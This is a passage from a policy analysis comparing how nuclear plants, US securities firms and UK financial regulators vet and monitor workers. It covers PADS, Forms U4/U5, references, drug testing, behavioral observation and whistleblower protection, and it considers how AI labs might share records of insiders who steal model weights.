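The 2014 manual describes a three-member panel for workers who lose access they already had, in addition to the internal review and, for some union members, arbitration. The plant and the worker each choose one member, and the third is independent. The panel decides by majority, and the two sides split the cost. Its decision binds the plant unless it would break NRC rules. Applicants can't use the panel, and neither can people whose denial involves drugs or is based on a felony conviction.

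If a worker wins the review, the plant has to correct or delete whatever the review found inaccurate. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for workers says that information about a withdrawal of access stays on file for five years, even after the worker gets access back.

### Who controls the database

In January 2018 NextEra Energy, which owned several nuclear plants, left the Nuclear Energy Institute because it disagreed with the institute's lobbying for subsidies. The institute then cut off NextEra's access to PADS, days before an outage at the company's St. Lucie plant in Florida.

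NextEra sued, saying the institute had demanded $860,000 to restore access, according to Courthouse News' *Nuclear Plant Loses Access to Background Check Database*. The institute kept sending NextEra the data it needed to comply with federal rules, and the outage went ahead on schedule. But the company said it had to use a slower, more expensive method to screen workers.

The split also threatened to cost other plants money, because a database is less useful when members are missing. Entergy, another large operator, had also left. E&E News reported that NextEra quoted an internal institute memo saying that excluding the two companies could cost other plants hundreds of thousands of dollars during refueling outages. In September 2018 a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit because the agreement clearly limited PADS to members, according to CEO Update's *Judge dismisses data-access lawsuit against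 Nuclear Energy Institute*.

The ruling left a trade association in control of a system that its members use to meet a federal requirement. A company that disagreed with the association about energy policy had to pay dues or lose its best source of information about workers. An AI industry group that ran a shared record would have the same power over its members, who already disagree about regulation.

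### Securities firms: a form at each end of the job

When a securities firm hires a broker, it files Form U4, which covers the broker's past jobs, criminal charges, customer complaints and regulatory trouble. The firm must update the form within 30 days of learning about a change. When the broker leaves, the firm must file Form U5 within 30 days and give the broker a copy. Both forms go into CRD. FINRA publishes part of the record on BrokerCheck, a free website where customers can look up a broker.

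On Form U5, the firm states whether the broker left voluntarily, was allowed to resign, was discharged, or left for some other reason. It has to explain every category except a voluntary departure, as the law firm Bressler points out in its article *A Question of Privilege*. Even if the broker resigned, the firm must also answer separate questions about whether the broker was under internal review and whether they left after being accused of fraud, theft or breaking investment rules.

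BrokerCheck shows the public a departure that followed such accusations, but it leaves out some of what regulators and hiring firms can read in CRD. A broker's record normally stays on BrokerCheck for ten years after they leave the industry, and the most serious entries stay longer.

The next firm has to read a broker's Form U5 but can hire the broker despite a bad one, unless the facts amount to a statutory disqualification. A denial in PADS, by contrast, bars the person automatically.

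A firm can also amend the form. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-23* (2009) announced that firms would be able to change the date of a departure and the reason for it, and a later FINRA guide tells them to explain any change to the reason. A firm can use an amendment to fix a mistake, but it can also offer one in a settlement with a former employee.

### British regulatory references

The United Kingdom has no public form like the U5. Under Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules, financial firms must seek references from a candidate's employers over the past six years when hiring a senior manager or anyone else whose job could seriously harm customers. The rules have covered banks and insurers since March 2017 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

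A regulated employer must answer a reference request on a standard template. It must report breaches of the FCA's conduct rules that led to discipline, any finding that the person wasn't fit for the job, and anything else relevant to their fitness. The usual time limit is six years, but there is none for serious misconduct.

The handbook closes two gaps familiar to American employers. A firm may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose in a reference, so a departing banker can't negotiate to have information left out. If the firm discovers misconduct after giving the reference, but within six years of the person leaving, it generally has to send the new employer an update.

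The reference must be true, accurate, fair and based on documented facts. Fairness normally means that the employee has had a chance to comment on the accusations, although the firm doesn't have to show them the reference. An employee can also sue over a careless reference, because the House of Lords held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) that an employer owes a former employee a duty of care when writing one. An insurance company had described Spring as a man of little or no integrity, and another company then refused to take him on.

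| | PADS | Forms U4 and U5 | UK references |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A decision about access, or withdrawn consent | Hiring, departure, or a change in the facts | A request from a new employer |
| Who sees it | Participating plants and the NRC | Regulators and hiring firms, with part of it public | The firm that asked |
| How long it lasts | Denials since 1997 remain identifiable, but plants may discard the file after five years | Indefinitely in CRD, usually ten years after leaving on BrokerCheck | Six years, or no limit for serious misconduct |
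| What it does | Bars the person until a full new review | Informs the next firm | Informs the next firm |
| How a worker contests it | Internal review, sometimes arbitration | Arbitration | Comments beforehand, or a lawsuit |

All of these systems have difficulty with people who resign during an investigation. At a nuclear plant, the unfinished matter goes into PADS with the name of the company that holds the details. A securities firm must disclose the internal review on Form U5 if it concerns fraud, theft or a breach of investment rules. The British system is weaker here because the required entries mostly concern findings and discipline. If the employer drops the investigation when the person leaves, there may be no finding to report.

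### How firms avoid giving the real reason

A securities firm that files a frank Form U5 bears the cost if the broker sues, while other firms and their customers get most of the benefit. The firm therefore has a reason to write only that the broker "violated company policy," which is less than FINRA requires. Mitchell (2016) notes in *FINRA By-Law Article V, Section 3 and FINRA Rules 1122 and 2010* that firms must provide complete and accurate information and that filing a false form breaks FINRA's rules.

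But FINRA can't check every form. According to a FINRA disciplinary decision that Mitchell quotes, FINRA "must depend on its members to report to it accurately and clearly". Sometimes a firm has the facts and doesn't pass them on. BrokeAndBroker describes a case in which 22 people reported events such as bankruptcies on their firm's annual questionnaire, but FINRA said the firm didn't update their Forms U4 in time.

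Negotiated departures are harder to detect. A firm that wants to remove a broker without a dispute can let them resign and call the departure voluntary, so it doesn't have to write an explanation. This is dishonest if the firm forced the broker out, but both sides benefit, and FINRA may never hear about it unless a customer complains.

Firms can also exaggerate on Form U5. A broker who moves to a competitor usually tries to take clients along, and an accusation on the form could appear just as the broker is calling them. Even if the broker eventually disproves it, the clients may have already decided to stay with the old firm.

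Employees who report wrongdoing face a similar danger. In 2016, when Wells Fargo was in trouble for opening millions of accounts that customers didn't want, NPR reported that former workers said the bank had damaged their Form U5 records after they objected to opening such accounts. If the workers were right, the bank took a form meant to warn the industry about misconduct and used it against people who had tried to stop misconduct.

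### How far the law protects what firms write

States disagree about whether a broker can sue a firm for defamation over a Form U5. New York gives firms absolute immunity, so the broker loses even if the firm lied. The state's highest court adopted this rule in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), reasoning that the form is a first step in regulators' investigations of misconduct.

Many other states give firms only qualified immunity, which a firm loses if it acts in bad faith. The Uniform Securities Act of 2002, a model law for states, protects a firm unless it knew or should have known that a statement was materially false, or recklessly ignored whether the statement was true.

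California law is less predictable. An appeals court there gave Form U5 statements absolute protection in *Fontani v. Wells Fargo Investments* (2005). But in *Tilkey v. Allstate Insurance Company* (2020), another appeals court upheld a defamation finding because a dismissed broker had been forced to repeat the company's accusation when he applied for other jobs. The title of Bressler's article calls this area of law "still unsettled".

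Most of these disputes go to FINRA arbitrators. They don't always explain their decisions, and courts rarely overrule them, so a firm can't be sure that a state's immunity rule will protect it. In 2026 FINRA began a broad review of its arbitration rules, including those for defamation claims over Form U5. JD Supra's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum* reports that commenters want arbitrators to make explicit findings of falsity and malice before awarding damages.

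That change would make it safer for firms to be frank, but harder for brokers to win when a firm has been careless. Absolute immunity goes too far for a record that can end a career, because it protects deliberate lies. Qualified immunity is a better compromise, provided that firms keep the evidence behind what they write.

### Erasing a broker's record

A broker can ask arbitrators to remove information from CRD and BrokerCheck, a process the industry calls expungement. Some brokers use it to challenge what a former firm wrote on Form U5, but most research on expungement concerns customer complaints.

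Expungement is supposed to be rare, but arbitrators have often granted it. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors, found in 2013 that arbitrators had granted it in 96.9 percent of the settled cases it studied from mid-2009 through 2011. Customers who have settled have little reason to oppose the request, so arbitrators often hear only the broker's side.

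In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) studied about 6,660 expungement requests from 2007 to 2016 and found that roughly 70 percent succeeded. Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. That comparison is a little unfair, since some brokers do riskier work and attract more complaints, deserved or not. But if arbitrators had mostly removed false accusations, these brokers' rate of new misconduct should have been much closer to the average.

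FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. Many requests now go to three randomly chosen arbitrators, who must all agree, and state regulators can take part. The 2026 review has reopened the wider argument about fairness. PIABA's president called the possible changes the "industry's wish list", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* (2026).

A shared record needs a way to remove false entries, but the person deciding on a removal should hear from someone who has a reason to defend the entry. If the former employer has settled and the customer is no longer involved, an independent official could do this.

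### What AI labs could share

Researchers and engineers often move between a few AI labs. Suppose a lab catches an engineer copying research files to a personal drive and lets him resign. A rival may hire him a month later after a former manager confirms only his dates of employment. A record shared between labs could prevent this, although it wouldn't help with someone who has never been caught.

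The record should be much narrower than Form U5. It could cover confirmed cases of:

- copying model weights or research secrets without permission
- giving an outsider access to the lab's systems
- deliberately disabling a security control
- lying during vetting

Each entry could give the date, the type of finding, whether the person disputes it, and which lab holds the file. Entries should leave out performance reviews, pay, political views and vague doubts about loyalty. An unfinished investigation needs its own label, as it has in PADS, and a deadline by which the lab must reach a finding or remove the entry.

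Labs shouldn't copy the nuclear industry's bar. Suppose 2,000 people leave a group of labs each year, the labs report 20 of them, and two of those reports are wrong. Those two people will have to explain themselves to their next employer if a report only prompts questions, but they may have to leave the field if it bars them from every lab.

Whoever runs the database will have power over both workers and labs. A trade association could cut off access for a lab that leaves the association, as the Nuclear Energy Institute did to NextEra. A commercial screening company would be more independent of the labs' politics, but it would depend on the labs for its income. A government agency could give workers a proper hearing, but none has the job now. The labs could avoid the problem by not building a database and instead following the British approach, in which the hiring lab would ask the previous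 one directly and the answer would go to nobody else.

Whistleblowers need particular protection. An employee who copies internal documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous may look like a thief in the lab's logs. Before a lab reports anyone for taking information, someone outside the lab should find out where the information went and whether the employee had raised a safety or legal concern. The lab's managers can't investigate this fairly if the concern was about them.

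### California law

California law makes it safer for an employer to answer a question about a former employee than to volunteer a warning. Under section 1050 of the state's Labor Code, a person who uses a misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job commits a misdemeanor, and section 1054 lets the employee sue for triple damages. Section 1053 allows an employer to give a truthful reason for a departure in response to a "special request". But giving the reason without such a request is prima facie evidence of a violation, which the employer then has to rebut.

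A lab that automatically uploaded the reason for each departure would therefore take a legal risk that a lab answering a rival's written request would not. It might defend itself by proving that an entry was true, but it would start at a disadvantage. The labs could reduce the risk by uploading only a note that a file exists and releasing the contents when a hiring lab asks, though even the note might reveal why someone left.

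California's Civil Code also protects an employer that answers a prospective employer's questions about a worker, as long as it relies on credible evidence and acts without malice. Again, the protection applies only if the prospective employer asked. The state's Labor Code prohibits retaliation against employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and a damaging entry in such an employee's record could be evidence of retaliation.

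A shared database would probably also fall under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers organizations that regularly assemble information about people and supply it to employers, including those that do so "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". Its operator would then have duties to workers, such as investigating entries they dispute. The Act generally doesn't cover a lab that only describes its own experience with a former employee, which is another advantage of direct references.

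### Antitrust law

It is illegal for rival employers to agree not to compete for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's staff. The companies settled with the government, and in 2015 four of them agreed to pay $415 million to end a lawsuit by employees. If AI labs used a shared register to discourage people from changing jobs, they could face similar claims.

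Sharing information isn't automatically illegal, though. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement companies to exchange information that helped them avoid being cheated by buyers, because they hadn't agreed on how to treat those buyers. A year later, in *Anderson v. Shipowners Association of the Pacific Coast*, it held that a sailor could use antitrust law to challenge a scheme that required every sailor to register with the shipowners' associations before any member could hire him.

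Labs would be in a stronger position if each made its own hiring decisions. They should never agree to reject everyone who has an entry in the shared record, and the recruiters and managers who set pay shouldn't be able to browse it to see who is leaving a competitor.

AI labs that share dismissal records should also give the people affected reasons and a chance to respond. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers and refused to explain why. Federal law let the exchange regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that it could still be liable under antitrust law because it had given the dealers no notice or hearing. AI labs would have no such law to cite in their defense.

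Nuclear operators share vetting records because the NRC requires it, but that requirement doesn't protect everything they do together from lawsuits. Workers have accused them of conspiring to hold down wages across "100% of the nuclear power generation labor market", as quoted in Law360's *Dorrell et al v. Constellation Energy Corporation et al*. NextEra agreed in May 2026 to pay $9.5 million to settle. In August a judge ruled for other operators because the workers' claims, as written, came too late, according to PYMNTS's *Nuclear Power Companies Win Early Dismissal of Worker Wage-Fixing Suit* (2026). Labs that met to discuss security records would need a lawyer present to keep them from discussing salaries.

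## Watching for changes after access is granted

A worker who was honest when hired may later fall into debt, start drinking heavily, come to resent the company, or accept money from someone outside it. Background checks and shared records cover only the past, so nuclear plants keep monitoring workers after granting them access. They rely on coworkers' reports, workers' own reports of arrests, periodic rechecks, and drug and alcohol tests.

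### How behavioral observation works

Everyone in a nuclear plant's access program, including contractors and managers, must watch for worrying conduct by others in the program and report it. The Code of Federal Regulations calls this behavioral observation.

Workers learn what to look for before they get access. The training can be a lecture, a video, required reading or a computer course, and new workers must pass a comprehensive examination. Those who fail get more training and take another test. After this initial training, workers either complete a refresher course or pass the examination again about every 12 months.

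The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a guide for licensees, gives examples of conduct worth reporting, such as an unusual interest in security procedures or involvement in work outside a person's normal job. It also describes how an insider might prepare for sabotage, for example by photocopying sensitive documents, photographing security systems or learning how shifts rotate. Much of this conduct can be innocent. A new employee, for instance, may ask about the alarms out of curiosity.

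Suppose a mechanic sees a maintenance planner photographing the door to a vital area and hears that he has been asking guards when they change shifts. The report would go through these steps:

1. The mechanic tells the reviewing official, a supervisor or another manager named in the plant's procedures.
2. Anyone else who receives the report must promptly pass it to the reviewing official.
3. The official reassesses the planner's access and decides what to investigate, based on everything the plant knows about him.
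4. If the official has reason to doubt that the planner is trustworthy or reliable, the official must suspend or end his access while the investigation continues.

The second step stops a supervisor from withholding a report to keep a useful worker on the job. It also brings reports from different departments to one person. A guard and a mechanic may each have noticed something minor about the planner, and the official may be the only one who sees that the two reports are related.

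The rule sets no deadline for the official to finish the investigation. It entitles workers to an internal review only when a plant denies or ends their access, so the planner could spend weeks under suspension with no formal way to challenge it.

A suspension can also affect a worker's next job application. Nuclear plants are not allowed to make applicants disclose a past suspension that resulted from reporting their own arrest or from an overdue recheck, if it was resolved in their favor. This protection doesn't cover suspensions that began with a coworker's report, even if the reviewing official found nothing wrong.

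### Reporting one's own arrests

Workers must promptly report any arrest, charge, indictment or conviction, and any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a required court appearance. They don't have to report minor matters such as parking violations and speeding tickets. The reviewing official must evaluate the report on the day it arrives and decide whether the worker keeps access.

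The duty to report arrests works partly because the plant will eventually run another criminal record check. If that check reveals a drunk-driving arrest that a worker hid, the failure to report it is itself sufficient cause to end their access. Reporting a minor charge is therefore usually safer than hiding it. A worker whose arrest would probably end their access anyway has less reason to report it.

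### Yearly reviews and rechecks

A supervisor must review each worker at least once a year. If the supervisor hasn't seen enough of the worker to form a reasonable opinion, the supervisor must interview them. Plants also repeat some of the original checks, more often for people in the most powerful jobs, whom the NRC's guide calls the "critical group".

| Check | Most workers | Critical group |
|---|---|---|
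| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |
| Criminal record and credit | Every five years | Every three years |
| Psychological assessment | Not repeated while access continues | Every five years |

The plant must complete the criminal and credit checks within 30 days of each other, so that the official sees both at about the same time. If a recheck is late, the plant must suspend the worker's access until it is done, which gives managers a strong reason to keep to the schedule.

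The intervals still leave long gaps. If arrests are equally likely at any point between checks, an arrest that a worker hides will be, on average, two and a half years old when a five-year recheck finds it, or a year and a half old with a three-year recheck. Rechecks therefore work better as a backstop for self-reporting than as a way to find problems quickly.

### Drug and alcohol testing

Fitness-for-duty rules require plants to test workers before granting access, at random afterwards, when there is specific reason for suspicion, after certain accidents, and to follow up on earlier violations. Each year, a plant must carry out half as many random tests as there are people in the program.

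*Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026), citing a presentation by NRC officials, reports that 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the highest total in five years. Plants caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. The number of people tested also changes from year to year, so the totals don't show that drug use rose.

Draft figures for 2021 in the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022) show how the results differ by type of test:

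| Test in 2021 | People tested | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 63,044 | 733 | 1.16% |
| Random | 45,528 | 274 | 0.60% |

Applicants test positive for drugs about twice as often as workers chosen at random, even though applicants know a test is coming and could stop using drugs beforehand. This is probably partly because the first test removes many drug users before they can enter the random pool.

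According to the NRC, contractors test positive two to three times as often as licensees' own employees on both kinds of test. Attempts to cheat make up about 25 to 30 percent of the industry's drug testing violations each year, and contractors probably make most of them, since employees rarely try. Most attempts involve a sample that didn't come from the person's body, such as synthetic urine, which workers can smuggle in because plants normally let them give urine samples in private.

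A positive test for marijuana may be weak evidence of whether someone would sabotage a reactor. Bringing synthetic urine to the test gives the reviewing official more reason for concern, because it shows planning and a willingness to deceive the plant, which bears directly on trustworthiness.

Random testing can also find problems that nobody at work has noticed. Moltzen describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who took a random test on July 17, 2025. He performed reactor duties two days later, before the result came back. On July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal limit, and he tested positive again two months later when he tried to regain access. No supervisor had identified a reason to test him, so behavioral observation had missed the case.

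### Proposed changes to testing

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would cut the random testing rate for most licensee employees from 50 to 25 percent. The 50 percent rate would still apply to contractors, licensed operators, security staff, the people who run the testing program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work.

Moltzen reports that the change would eliminate an estimated 12,600 tests a year, which implies it would affect roughly 50,000 employees. If the positive rate for those tests would have been 0.3 percent, half the overall rate in 2021, plants would miss about 38 positive results a year.

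The change would also weaken deterrence. If every selection is random and independent, a worker's chance of being tested at least once in a year would fall from about 39 percent to 22 percent. Over three years, it would fall from about 78 percent to 53 percent.

The NRC bases the proposal on about 35 years of data showing that few employees test positive. But those employees worked under the higher testing rate, which may be one reason so few tested positive. New York State objected that the NRC had provided no "substantive analysis" to support the cut, and the electrical workers' union also criticized the proposed changes.

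The proposal would also make cheating harder by letting plants collect saliva instead of urine for any test, with a collector watching the whole time. Currently, plants may use saliva only when a urine test would need direct observation, for example because someone already suspects cheating.

The proposal would also require refresher training on fitness for duty, which covers how to recognize impairment in a coworker, every two years instead of every year. It would let professionals assess a possibly impaired worker by video, but someone with the right training would have to be in the room with the worker because, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, a remote assessor can't smell alcohol.

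A separate proposal from May 2026 covers microreactors and other plants where an accident would do less harm. According to Pillsbury, it would let supervisors observe workers by live video and plants use hair tests and entrance scanners that passively detect drugs or alcohol. A positive result from a hair test or scanner would generally lead to a conventional test before any punishment.

NRC staff also proposed retiring the separate inspection procedure on fitness for duty, according to ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Nuclear News reported that the commissioners approved the overhaul in April 2026. Inspectors would therefore have fewer hours to check how plants handle any changes to testing.

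An AI lab has much less reason than a nuclear plant to test staff for drugs, because a reactor operator who is high can cause an accident within minutes, while someone who steals model weights may well be sober.

### Whether coworkers report what they see

Behavioral observation depends on people being willing to report their colleagues. The best evidence on this comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research group. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed security and management staff at about 20 federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and workers. Government rules already required supervisors and workers to report a wide range of conduct by colleagues with security clearances, but the agencies received few reports.

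People told the researchers they would report conduct with an obvious connection to national security, such as a colleague mishandling secrets. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts, marital trouble or emotional problems. They often considered these private, didn't understand what such problems had to do with security, and worried that a report would ruin a colleague's career instead of getting the person help.

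Interviews and focus groups reveal people's reasons better than they measure behavior. Someone who says they would report a spy may hesitate when the suspect is a friend and the evidence is a strange remark at lunch. The low number of reports is stronger evidence of how people behave, although it doesn't show how much reportable conduct they saw.

Other research suggests that coworkers often do notice something. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program studied 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Their report, *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney et al., 2005), found that about 80 percent of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried people at work beforehand, such as arguing with colleagues or being absent.

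The study looked only at people who went on to commit sabotage, so it can't show how well such behavior predicts sabotage. If 5 percent of workers argue with colleagues and miss work, a company with 3,000 staff will have about 150 such people, and probably none of them is a saboteur. A reviewing official should treat a report of such behavior as a reason to ask what is wrong, and the cause will usually be stress, illness or a bad manager.

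PERSEREC's researchers recommended giving workers a short, clear list of conduct that they must report. Such a list should work better than asking workers to judge whether a colleague seems untrustworthy. An AI lab could require staff to report anyone who copies model weights to an unapproved device, borrows another person's login or asks for access they don't need. Staff would probably report these acts more often than a colleague's heavy drinking or gambling.

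Coworkers tend to excuse financial trouble and may not know about it, so employers need another source of information. Nuclear plants use periodic credit checks, which the June 2026 proposal would drop for existing staff.

People are also more willing to report a colleague's personal problem if they expect the employer to help. Nuclear plants must offer an employee assistance program with confidential assessment, short-term counseling and referrals to treatment. But counselors can alert the plant if they believe a worker is likely to hurt someone, or has been impaired on duty and still has a substance abuse disorder. In its guide, the NRC asks plants to pass on such warnings without giving the impression that seeking help leads to punishment. That is hard, because workers will hear about a colleague who lost access after seeing a counselor but not about the many who got help and kept working.

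### When a report punishes a dissenter

A system that rewards suspicion can be used against people who cause trouble for managers. An engineer who keeps questioning a repair may seem angry, secretive or unusually interested in systems outside their job. A manager could honestly mistake this for a security problem, or use it as a pretext to get rid of the engineer. The official may then have to suspend the engineer's access, and the engineer can't work without it.

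The NRC's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits licensees and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns with their employer or the NRC, for refusing to break nuclear safety rules, or for testifying about violations. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may get back pay and reinstatement. The NRC can fine the company or act against its license. From 2020 through 2024 the agency received between 170 and 270 allegations a year about reactors, other facilities and their suppliers, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

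The rule doesn't protect a whistleblower from discipline for other reasons. If a worker reports a safety violation in May and comes to work drunk in June, the plant can still withdraw the worker's access. So most disputes are about the employer's motive, which is hard to prove when the employer can cite a security concern and withhold the names of the people who raised it.

In the late 1980s, Shannon Doyle applied to a contractor, Hydro Nuclear Services, for temporary work at a nuclear plant. Hydro required applicants to authorize a background investigation and to release former employers from liability for what they disclosed. Doyle refused to sign because he feared the release would leave him with no remedy if a former employer blacklisted him, and Hydro didn't hire him. The Department of Labor ruled in Doyle's favor, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in *Doyle v. United States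 Secretary of Labor* (2002). Hydro had asked every applicant to sign the same form, which made it difficult to show that the company had punished him for protected activity. A vetting requirement that applies to everyone can therefore survive a legal challenge, even if whistleblowers have more to fear from it.

Fear of retaliation is common even where retaliation is illegal. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. These were employees' perceptions, and some may have mistaken an ordinary decision for reprisal. But perceived reprisals can still discourage reporting, because people decide whether to speak up based on what they expect to happen.

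This problem is acute for AI labs because their staff often disagree about whether the company's work is safe. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts.

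A lab that adopts behavioral observation could easily produce more disputes like this one. Its employees might stop raising safety concerns if they thought a colleague could report them as disloyal, and the lab would lose needed warnings. The lab should make clear that employees are not to be reported for criticizing the company, contacting a regulator or refusing to work on a project. As with dismissal records, an outsider should handle the case if the employee had raised a concern about the person who reported them. The lab should also keep paying a suspended employee until it reaches a decision.

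### How finance watches its staff

Securities firms rely less on coworkers and more on supervision, surveillance and disclosure. FINRA requires a firm to assign each registered person to a supervisor and to review business correspondence and transactions. Brokers must tell the firm about outside jobs and investment accounts they hold elsewhere, and the firm can check those accounts for insider trading.

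Much of this surveillance tracks what people do with their access, whereas behavioral observation relies on impressions of what kind of person they are. An investigator can check the time, amount and account of a suspicious trade. A colleague's unease offers much less to check, and the person under suspicion may be unable to disprove it. Surveillance also makes it less likely that someone will be punished for being unpopular, although managers can still choose whose records to examine closely.

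The FDIC recommends that bank employees spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties. An embezzler often has to keep adjusting the books to hide missing money, so whoever fills in may discover the fraud. The same rule wouldn't help much against someone who copies model weights once and doesn't have to keep covering it up.

AI labs can borrow more from trade surveillance. Their systems can log who opened a file, how much data left a server and who changed a permission. A lab could compare these logs with each person's assigned work and investigate large differences. But it would have to protect the logs from the administrators it is watching, and logs can't show what a researcher remembers and repeats to someone outside.

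Finance does little to recheck criminal records. The SEC's rule requires fingerprints when a person joins a firm but does not require a new set every few years. Firms depend on brokers to disclose new charges so that the firms can update Form U4. A back-office worker who never filed that form may have no duty to disclose them unless the firm imposes one.

### Continuous record checks

Since 2014, the FBI has offered a service called Rap Back, which keeps workers' fingerprints on file and sends an alert when new prints match. An employer could learn of an arrest within days this way, but only organizations with legal authority can use the service. The federal government has also moved many people with security clearances from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting, which uses automated searches of criminal, financial and other records.

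The same idea has come up for hospitals, universities and companies that hold dangerous radioactive materials. The NRC requires them to repeat the FBI check only every ten years for people with unescorted access to larger quantities, so the check would find a hidden arrest an average of five years after it happened. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (April 2026) proposed wider changes to the agency's security rules for these materials.

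In *Continuous Vetting and the Challenges of Expanded Access to Information*, Crowe (2026) argues that these organizations need continuous vetting because they are valuable targets and less heavily regulated than nuclear plants. Crowe, who manages a national security research program, recommends vetting each person in proportion to what they can access and what sensitive information they know. A hospital might therefore monitor the technician who maintains a powerful radiation source more closely than a receptionist.

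Crowe also raises ethical and legal questions about using AI and publicly available information, such as social media posts, to monitor staff. An arrest alert reports a specific event that the worker can explain or dispute. Software that reads posts for signs of disloyalty would produce far more false alarms, and would probably flag employees who criticize their employer in public. A lab that wants continuous checks should start with arrest alerts, if it can get legal access to them, and should not monitor its employees' opinions.

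## How well the nuclear and finance systems have worked

Nobody knows how much theft or sabotage these systems have prevented. Serious insider acts are rare, particularly at nuclear plants, and no record exists of people who never applied because they expected to fail a check. Every US nuclear plant vets its workers, so researchers have no unvetted plants for comparison.

Suppose, using invented figures, that vetting cuts serious sabotage across the nuclear industry from an average of two acts a decade to one. If the acts are independent, the chance of a decade without serious sabotage is 37 percent with vetting and 14 percent without it. A decade without any is therefore only weak evidence that vetting works.

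Most of the evidence is about whether employers carried out the required checks. An auditor can measure this by opening 100 files and counting how many lack a call to a former employer. Evidence on whether vetting prevented harm is much harder to find. Checks have to be carried out to be useful, but an employer can do one perfectly and still learn nothing that predicts misconduct.

### Nuclear audits and inspections

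The audits that licensees must arrange about every 24 months mainly test compliance, and so do the NRC's inspections. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 81000.01 Access Authorization* (2024) directs inspectors to verify that a licensee is following its approved security plan and that its program provides assurance that workers are trustworthy and reliable. Inspectors can judge the second point only from files, procedures and interviews, because no plant can record how much sabotage its vetting has prevented.

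The NRC tests armed guards more directly, by staging mock attacks to see whether the guards stop them. According to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024), 18 of the 184 security inspections in 2023 were such exercises. Vetting seems to have no equivalent, such as sending screeners a fake applicant with a hidden dismissal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) reported in April that the NRC had decided to phase out the mock attacks it leads itself.

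Plants don't appear to publish how many applicants they turn down. The electrical workers' union counted 371 people who lost their access and their jobs over 32 years, but its count leaves out applicants rejected at the start. Even a full count would be hard to interpret. A 1 percent denial rate, for example, could mean that screeners were catching most of the bad risks, that few bad risks applied, or that reviewing officials were too lenient.

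The most revealing outside review is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010), although the agency blacked out large parts of it before release. The Inspector General is the NRC's internal watchdog. The audit found that NRC inspectors, who visited each plant's program every three years, couldn't search PADS themselves and had to ask the licensee for the data. One inspector described looking over a plant employee's shoulder at the screen. The evidence of compliance therefore depended partly on the companies under inspection. The auditors worried that the data might be incomplete or wrong, and recommended that the NRC get direct access.

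### Sharif Mobley

In March 2010, authorities in Yemen arrested and charged Sharif Mobley, an American they suspected of belonging to al Qaeda. He had worked as a laborer at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to all of them. The audit began after a senator and a congressman asked the Inspector General to find out how he had been given that access.

Mobley spent 88 weeks at the plants, 76 of them at Salem and Hope Creek, neighboring plants in New Jersey. He carried supplies and helped with maintenance, according to Security Magazine's *Al Qaeda Suspect's Work at Nuclear Sites Prompts Call for Probe*. He had no access to computer systems or protected details of plant security. In the published parts of the audit, the auditors report no harm to any plant and don't accuse any licensee of skipping a required check.

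Accounts differ on when he became a risk. Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening* dated his alleged radicalization to 2006 and noted that he passed background checks as late as 2008. NRC managers told the auditors there was no evidence that he had been radicalized before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If the managers were right, his earlier background investigations couldn't have detected it, and the plants would have had to notice the change while he was working there.

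An industry investigation after Mobley's arrest found that he had told colleagues they were brothers in the union but "if a Holy War comes, look out". He had also called non-Muslims infidels and looked at unusual websites on his own computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of this, but it came out only during the investigation.

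These signs look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. Many religious people believe theirs is the only true faith, so a plant that treated that belief as a warning sign would flag many harmless workers and probably break the law. The remark about a holy war is different because it suggests violence toward colleagues. A reviewing official who heard about it could have asked Mobley what he meant, talked to others on his crew and, if necessary, called the FBI.

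The training gave coworkers little reason to report it. NRC inspectors told the auditors that behavioral observation was mainly about recognizing substance abuse, and the published list of signs includes tired eyes, shaky hands and temper outbursts. The NRC's 2022 guide adds examples of how an insider might prepare for sabotage, but someone still has to decide to report a remark made at work.

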